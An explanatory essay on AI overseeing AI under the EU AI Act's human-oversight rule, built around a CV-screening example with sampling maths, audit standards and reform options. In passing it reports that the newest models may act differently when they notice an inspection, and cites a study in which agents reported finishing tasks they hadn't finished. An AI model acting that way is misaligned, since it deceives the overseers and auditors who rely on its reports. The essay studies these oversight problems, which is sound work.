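According to the opening post of *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a thread on a forum that the Commission hosts, the largest uncertainty that deployers report is whether inspectors will ask for records of each action, each session or each day. Daily totals would be useless for the CV example, since "9,712 passed" looks the same whether 10 or 500 of them are faulty. In a reply, Remy Wehrung adds that the oversight tools also need to be open to inspection, or companies will end up using systems they aren't allowed to verify to prove compliance. Henri Sirkkavaara agrees and uses the thread to promote an open-source tool.

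### Why people have to read the unflagged cases

Logs record what the overseeing AI did with each case, but not whether it was right. In the example, about 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are faulty each day (10 of 9,712), but the employer can't know this without having someone check unflagged outputs.

Suppose the employer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample must be large enough that, if the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no faults would be at most 5%. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 2,995. For any small rate *p*, the answer is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

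| Rate the employer wants to rule out | Faulty outputs a day at that rate | Cases to read without finding a fault | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 300 | 25 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

The 250 hours are a little over 31 working days for one person, which is a lot of time to spend on a single number. But an employer whose recruiters already read 200 passed outputs a day would reach 3,000 in 15 working days without any extra reading.

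This employer would almost certainly fail the audit, and should, because its true fault rate is slightly above 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 cases would contain three faults on average. If the recruiters found exactly three, the employer could claim only that the rate was below about 0.26%, or 25 faulty outputs a day. A much better tool that let through only five faulty outputs a day could also fail, because a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one fault 79% of the time. The employer could plan an audit that allows for one fault, but it would then need about 4,750 cases.

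Only 2% of applicants have a foreign diploma, so the 3,000 cases include about 60 of their CVs. Even if all 60 are clean, the rate for that group could still be as high as about 5%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, recruiters would have to read every unflagged CV with a foreign diploma for about three weeks.

At a correlation of 0.5, another AI of the same quality reading the sample would catch only 45% of the faults that got past the first. It would have about a 25% chance of finding nothing wrong in this employer's 3,000 cases, compared with 5% for people who catch every fault, so the employer could get a clean report without having achieved the rate being checked.

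People don't catch every fault either. If recruiters notice 80% of the faults in the files they read, they need 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000. The auditor can estimate that rate by planting faults in the files and counting how many the recruiters notice. More AI layers would reduce the number of faults that get through, but there would always be some cases that no layer flagged. The employer can learn what faults those cases contain only through a check that doesn't share the AIs' blind spots, so human review of the unflagged cases has to continue.

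AI can still help by picking out extra cases for people to read, such as those that were almost flagged. People should read these in addition to the random sample, because a tool that doesn't recognise a particular diploma won't pick out the CVs that list it.

Any result soon goes out of date. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the 15 days, the recruiters will have read only about 1,500 cases for each version. That is enough to rule out a rate of 0.2% for either version, but not 0.1%.

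### What safety engineers know about shared failures

Engineers have worked on layered protection for decades, in a field called functional safety. It covers systems that prevent accidents, such as a valve that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The field's basic international standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. Among functions needed no more than about once a year, those at the lowest level must fail fewer than one in ten times they are needed, and those at the highest level fewer than one in 10,000. A checker that misses 10% of faults wouldn't quite reach the lowest level.

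Common-cause failure, in which one event disables several layers at once, is a more useful idea for auditors. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the nuclear plant's backup generators. Because such events happen, engineers estimate what share of failures will hit two sensors at the same time, rather than simply multiplying the sensors' failure rates. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100 occasions. Both would fail together once in 10,000 occasions if their failures were independent, but about six times in 10,000 if 5% of failures had a shared cause.

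IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating that share, which gives values of up to about 10% for sensors. At a correlation of 0.5, the two overseeing AIs would share 55% of their misses, so an engineer would be unlikely to count them as separate layers.

The engineers' remedy is to look for whatever the layers have in common. The two CV checkers could share an underlying model, or they could get their text from the same program. If that program scrambles two-column CVs, both checkers will misjudge those CVs no matter how different their models are. An auditor who only asked which company had made each model would miss this.

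IEC 61508 also requires a more independent assessor when the stakes are higher. An independent person can assess a function at the lowest level, but the highest level requires an independent organisation.

The comparison doesn't hold for failure rates. Parts that wear out do so at fairly steady rates, which engineers can measure over many years. An AI's faults are systematic, so the same kind of CV can trigger them every time, and an update can change them immediately. Ordinary software has the same problem, which IEC 61508 addresses mostly by prescribing how developers should write and test the code. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

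A sensor's task is also much clearer. It only has to detect whether something is blocking the lift door's light beam, whereas two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether a rejection was faulty. A sensor also doesn't change its behaviour because it has noticed an inspection, but auditors can no longer assume the same of the newest AI models.

### What financial auditors may leave to AI

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, says that using AI doesn't change who is responsible for a financial audit. The firm and the engagement partner, the senior auditor who leads the audit, "retain full responsibility for audit quality". International auditing standards also hold auditors responsible for the whole opinion when they rely on an outside expert, such as a property valuer. Under a similar rule, a named person would sign the audit of the hiring system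 and couldn't blame a tool for what it overlooked.

In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) on language models and AI agents in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance lists having one language model review another as one way to reduce errors, because different models may have different biases. It adds that even the same model can review its own work usefully if its instructions change. This is more hopeful than the measured correlations justify. But the guidance also warns that small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next, and that some risk of faulty output will always remain, though human review can reduce it.

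The amount of review expected depends on the task. In one worked example, an AI summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes. In another, an AI reads the company's sales contracts and scores each for the risk that the revenue is misstated. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold, but by default nobody reviews the AI's scoring of each contract.

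That second example is very close to AI triage of CVs, and a regulator has published it as an acceptable design, though only as an illustration. The imaginary firm tests the tool beforehand on many kinds of contract, including deliberately ambiguous ones, to see whether it refers those to a person. During the audit, staff check whether the results fit what they know about the company and watch for signs that risky contracts have fallen below the threshold.

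The guidance also sets out when to test a tool again, a question Langer and colleagues leave open. A firm may recertify a tool after a significant update, for a new use, when problems appear, when the rules change or after a certain time. Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors must document their use of AI tools in the file for each audit, although the firm can keep some of the technical detail centrally.

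Hiring differs from accounting in what counts as an acceptable error. A financial auditor gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one big enough to influence the people who rely on them. A €500 mistake in a billion euros of revenue doesn't matter, and other audit procedures cover the same revenue. In hiring, even one wrongly rejected applicant matters, and usually no other procedure will catch the mistake. So the contract example supports letting AI choose what people look at first, but it gives weaker support for people never looking at the rest.

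Financial auditors can often get outside evidence too, such as a bank's confirmation of how much money a company has in its account. Nobody holds a similar record of who should have had an interview. Financial auditors also belong to a regulated profession and can lose their licence for bad work. People who audit AI systems have no comparable profession yet.

### Who may audit in the EU

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own compliance, so the outside assessors that the Act calls "notified bodies" have no role in the CV example. They assess some biometric systems and products such as lifts. Unless the employer commissions an audit, the first outsider to examine its layers of AI might be a market surveillance authority following up a complaint.

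Where notified bodies do have a role, Article 31 sets the conditions. According to the text on Blue Note Logic's website, they must be independent of the provider whose system they assess and organise their work to protect their impartiality. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31* also requires them to always have enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI system, data and the Act's requirements. They must have the in-house expertise to evaluate any work that outside parties do for them.

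None of these conditions mentions audits done with AI. The staffing rule implies that people who know the subject must be present, but it doesn't stop them from using an AI to search a million log entries. The rule on outside work comes closest to guidance. An AI tool isn't an "external party", at least if the notified body runs it itself, but the same reasoning applies, because a body that can't judge the quality of its tool's work can't vouch for the certificate. The independence rule covers the notified body's relationship with the provider, but it doesn't address a body that checks a lift company's AI with a model from the same developer.

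### The auditors that American companies have promised to hire

In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to bring in outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor the models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and similar in structure to the EU's Code of Practice, which is also voluntary.

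The Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, those standards are for the companies' internal controls. They aren't standards for the auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

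The Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a critical gap. In her examples, a firm could assess controls it had helped design, or agree to a narrow scope that left out the main risks. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but her examples are realistic, and financial auditing has long had rules against both practices.

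These accounts of the Accord don't address audits done with AI either. The auditors will probably need AI, because they are to assess controls on models that produce far more than people could read. Many of the most capable models they could use come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies under audit. The contracts the companies are about to sign could close part of this gap by requiring the auditor to disclose which models it used, name a person responsible for the findings, and have people read a random sample of whatever its own AI passed as safe.

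## Should the law let AI replace some human overseers?

There is a reasonable case for letting AI replace the people who check individual outputs, if someone has shown that the AI does it well. The case is much weaker for replacing the people who set the limits, answer for the results and can stop the system. None of the main reform proposals would remove people altogether. They differ mostly in which work they would leave to people.

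In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about a broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, while Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task. Oversight is hard to classify under that distinction because it is a task whose purpose is control.

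### Is an applicant owed a human decision?

Some argue that the law should keep requiring human overseers even where AI makes fewer mistakes, because people are owed human judgement when a decision seriously affects them. A rejected applicant might accept losing to a stronger candidate but object that no person considered her. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the worry that nearly automatic decisions violate due process and human dignity. According to Mills, Amodei similarly expects that people will often want to keep control of a decision even where AI would make a better one.

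Supporters also argue that only people can answer for a decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops a version of this argument with the example of a research leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence and keeps declining students' requests for supervision. The students can demand an explanation from her even if she didn't foresee the problem and can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning, because she had the chance to take precautions when she set up the agent. She owes them an answer but doesn't necessarily deserve blame, since she might have a good justification or excuse. An AI could generate an explanation, but it holds no position that obliges it to give one and it can't make amends.

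Accountability requires only that someone answer for the system, and the research leader does this without reading every message. Only the claim that people are owed human judgement supports having a human decide each case.

Requiring a human overseer may create only the appearance of human judgement. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as its score informed the sentence without determining it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score can't change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it can, the software affects how long people spend in prison.

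The requirement can also leave the overseer to take the blame for the system's failures. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", and Melanie Fink, a legal scholar cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), uses the term "liability sponge". In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the technology should have answered for the arrest.

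A right to request that a person reconsider the result would preserve part of what supporters want. If 200 applicants a day made this request, the reviews would take recruiters about 17 hours a day, or two people's work. But the right would do little for the 400 applicants whose foreign diplomas the software didn't recognise, because they couldn't have known anything had gone wrong.

### AI guardians

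In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", AI systems that check whether other AI systems obey the law and correct those that don't. They argued that people can't do this unaided, because AI systems keep learning after launch, work in ways that even their programmers can't follow, and make many choices without human input.

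They described several kinds of guardian. A monitor in a self-driving car would stop it from learning to speed by copying human drivers. An auditor would examine a hospital system's treatment recommendations. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's computers, an enforcer would warn the contractor and, if it did nothing, alert its clients or suspend its security clearance. A guardian wouldn't have to be smarter than the system it watched. A household circuit breaker is much simpler than the electrical system it protects, but it's reliable and a person can trip it.

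Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, give an example close to CV screening. A bank's software rejects a disproportionate number of loan applications from African Americans, although the bank had told the supplier not to use race or substitutes for it, such as postcodes. A court wants to know whether someone built in the bias deliberately or the software learned it from the data. No expert can tell by reading the program, so Etzioni and Etzioni propose that an AI "interrogator" find out. They also want legislatures to require guardians that audit surveillance software.

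Some guardians could overrule people. If a passenger took over a self-driving car and drove dangerously, the guardian could steer it to the roadside and stop. A guardian for a hiring system might block a recruiter who kept reinstating friends. The two authors still want people to have an off-switch for both the guardian and the system it guards. They admit they have "no new answer" to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

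Etzioni and Etzioni expected guardians to respect privacy better than human inspectors because they would have no interests of their own. But a guardian without interests could still make the same mistakes as the system it checks, as the experiments on correlated errors show. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds that if AI monitoring leads people to trust AI agents more, a failure of the monitoring could do broad and lasting harm.

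An AI system that works well in one workplace may fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts a small experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second AI acting as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an employer would still be unwise to rely on a supplier's tests from another company's hiring department.

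### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green would move the main duty from the individual overseer to the government agency that chooses the algorithm. The law would assume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency produced evidence that it did.

The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. Green would ban some uses no matter how accurate the software is. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Its trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing and on openness about its code, training data and development.

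| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The top left cell allows AI to replace people, and Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. In CV screening, checking whether an applicant holds a required licence might belong in that cell. Judging whether an unusual career suits a job would fall outside it, because that requires weighing considerations that nobody can fully specify in advance.

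If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test them together before using it. Developers would first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the officials who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group. An employer could similarly plant faults for its recruiters to find before the software went live, and abandon the plan if they caught too few.

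Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust". Democracies assume that officials may be incompetent or badly motivated and build in safeguards, which is partly why citizens can trust them. Laux would treat AI overseers the same way. His principles include justification, limited terms of office, collective decisions and review by courts. For the employer, this might mean that two recruiters decide each contested rejection together and that overseers' appointments expire after a year.

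These proposals deal with something the AI Act largely leaves out. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, only the employer can fix the workload of a recruiter who has 40 files left at the end of the day.

But an institution can treat oversight as a formality, just as a tired recruiter can. An agency might commission an experiment designed to give a favourable result and attach it to a long report that no councillor reads. Green acknowledges that involving the public properly remains an open challenge. His last stage also has no obvious equivalent for private employers, which have no elected council. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that employment management systems generally don't trigger it.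 Where the assessment is required, it is done once or periodically, and AI agents can change their behaviour in between.

### Setting the limits in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people do more of their oversight before the AI acts. Checking every action an agent takes defeats the purpose of using one, and checking only overall results may reveal harm too late. The person in charge should therefore write what the paper calls a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person.

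In the agenda, the employer might tell the software to find qualified applicants, never reject anyone for a career break, treat equivalent qualifications equally, and refer any diploma it doesn't recognise to a recruiter. People would then repeatedly examine the results and revise the agenda, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes. For example, the research leader's agent had a sensible reason each time it declined a student, such as a full slot, and people could see that students were losing their supervision only by looking at a week of decisions.

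The proposal would add to human intervention during use rather than replace it, since the agenda specifies when a person must step in. It could still mean that people read far fewer outputs.

Its authors recognise the danger of "oversight theatre", in which a company writes an agenda and holds regular inspections without changing anything. They claim only that their approach makes such theatre easier to spot. In the CV example, the referral rule also works only if the software detects that it doesn't recognise a diploma. Software that confidently misreads one will never refer it. The account of responsibility assumes a single person in charge, so the employer would have to put a particular manager in that position. Its authors say that extending the account to an institution needs further work.

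The proposal calls for companies to defer high-risk uses if an agent can't follow the agenda or if people can't inspect and revise it properly, so it isn't a way to deploy agents sooner. According to the proposal, current agents probably fall short. It cites a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

### What if people can't control the agent?

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it, which is hard to achieve with agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

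Suppose the employer replaces its screening software with an agent that also emails applicants and books interviews. If the agent wrongly emails 300 rejections, a recruiter can stop it from sending more but can't unsend those. By the time someone corrects them, some applicants may have taken other jobs.

One could conclude from this that the law demands the impossible and should demand less, or equally that companies shouldn't yet use such agents for high-risk work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests a compromise in which the system holds any action that is hard to undo until a person approves it, while the agent carries on with work that doesn't depend on it. For example, rejections could wait in a queue while the agent booked interviews for other applicants. This would limit the damage from a fault, but if the queue grew by thousands of rejections a day, the employer would again need dozens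 of recruiters to clear it.

### Three ways to write a reform

Legislators who wanted to give AI a larger role could write the rule in at least three ways. The sample rules below are illustrations, not official proposals.

A performance standard would set a required result and leave open how to achieve it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes Article 14 as functional and relatively non-prescriptive, so the main change would be to drop the words "natural persons" and add a numerical limit, such as no more than one wrong output in 1,000 after checking.

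The employer's oversight AI couldn't meet that standard alone. If it reversed every output it flagged, it would wrongly reverse 198 sound outputs and miss ten faults, leaving 208 wrong results a day, about twice as many as with no checking. If recruiters decided the flagged cases without error, only the ten missed faults would remain, and the employer would just meet the standard. To replace the recruiters, a tool would have to catch, say, 95 of the 100 faults and wrongly reverse no more than five of the 9,900 sound outputs.

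The standard would also have to specify which errors count. When the AI wrongly overturns a rejection, the employer may waste an hour on an interview, whereas a wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a job. An average error rate can also hide the fact that the software treats one group badly. The employer would still need people to read a random sample, because it couldn't otherwise know the AI's error rate.

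A "deemed satisfied" clause would keep the human requirement but treat it as met under certain conditions. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has taken this approach since 2022 to its rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver, which counts as met while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules. For hiring software, the law might treat outputs that an overseeing AI has passed as overseen by people if:

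- someone independent has tested the AI on that employer's own applications;
- recruiters decide the flagged cases and read a random sample of the rest;
- any applicant can have a person reconsider the result while the job is still open;
- a named manager can halt both AIs and answers for how they work together.

This would give the employer the legal certainty it lacks today about the 9,712 unflagged outputs. But the conditions could become a checklist, and writing good ones is slow. Vera Lúcia Raposo complains in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act's harmonised standards are still unfinished. The standards are also meant to cover fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, so a standard that works in one may be almost meaningless in another. Conditions written for hiring would be more likely to work.

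A list of reserved decisions would name those that only people may take and leave the rest open to AI. It suits the view that people are owed human judgement, and lawmakers could use Green's test of discretion to choose the entries. If the list included every rejection, the employer would need almost as many recruiters as it would without an overseeing AI. If it included only contested rejections, two recruiters could do the work, but the list wouldn't require anyone to look for faults that applicants hadn't noticed. A person might also take a reserved decision in name only, by approving whatever the AI had prepared.

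The table compares the human work under each rule. It assumes five minutes per output, 8,000 rejections among the day's 10,000 outputs, and 200 applicants a day who contest their results.

| Rule | What recruiters read each day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard, with the current tool | 288 flagged outputs and a sample of 200 | 41 |
| "Deemed satisfied" clause | 288 flagged outputs, a sample of 200 and 200 contested results | 57 |
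| Reserved list that includes every rejection | 8,000 rejections | 667 |
| Reserved list that includes only contested rejections | 200 contested results | 17 |

For CV screening, the "deemed satisfied" clause seems the best of the three. It would require about seven recruiters instead of 104, and applicants would get a check without having to ask for it and a person to appeal to. Legislators could add a short reserved list covering contested rejections and the decision to restart the software after a serious fault.

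The ordinary human requirement would apply again whenever the employer stopped meeting the clause's conditions, which is a sensible fallback. If a supplier's update made the test results out of date, the employer would have to repeat the tests before relying on the clause again. Until then, it would probably have to slow the software down or switch it off, because it wouldn't have another 97 recruiters available.
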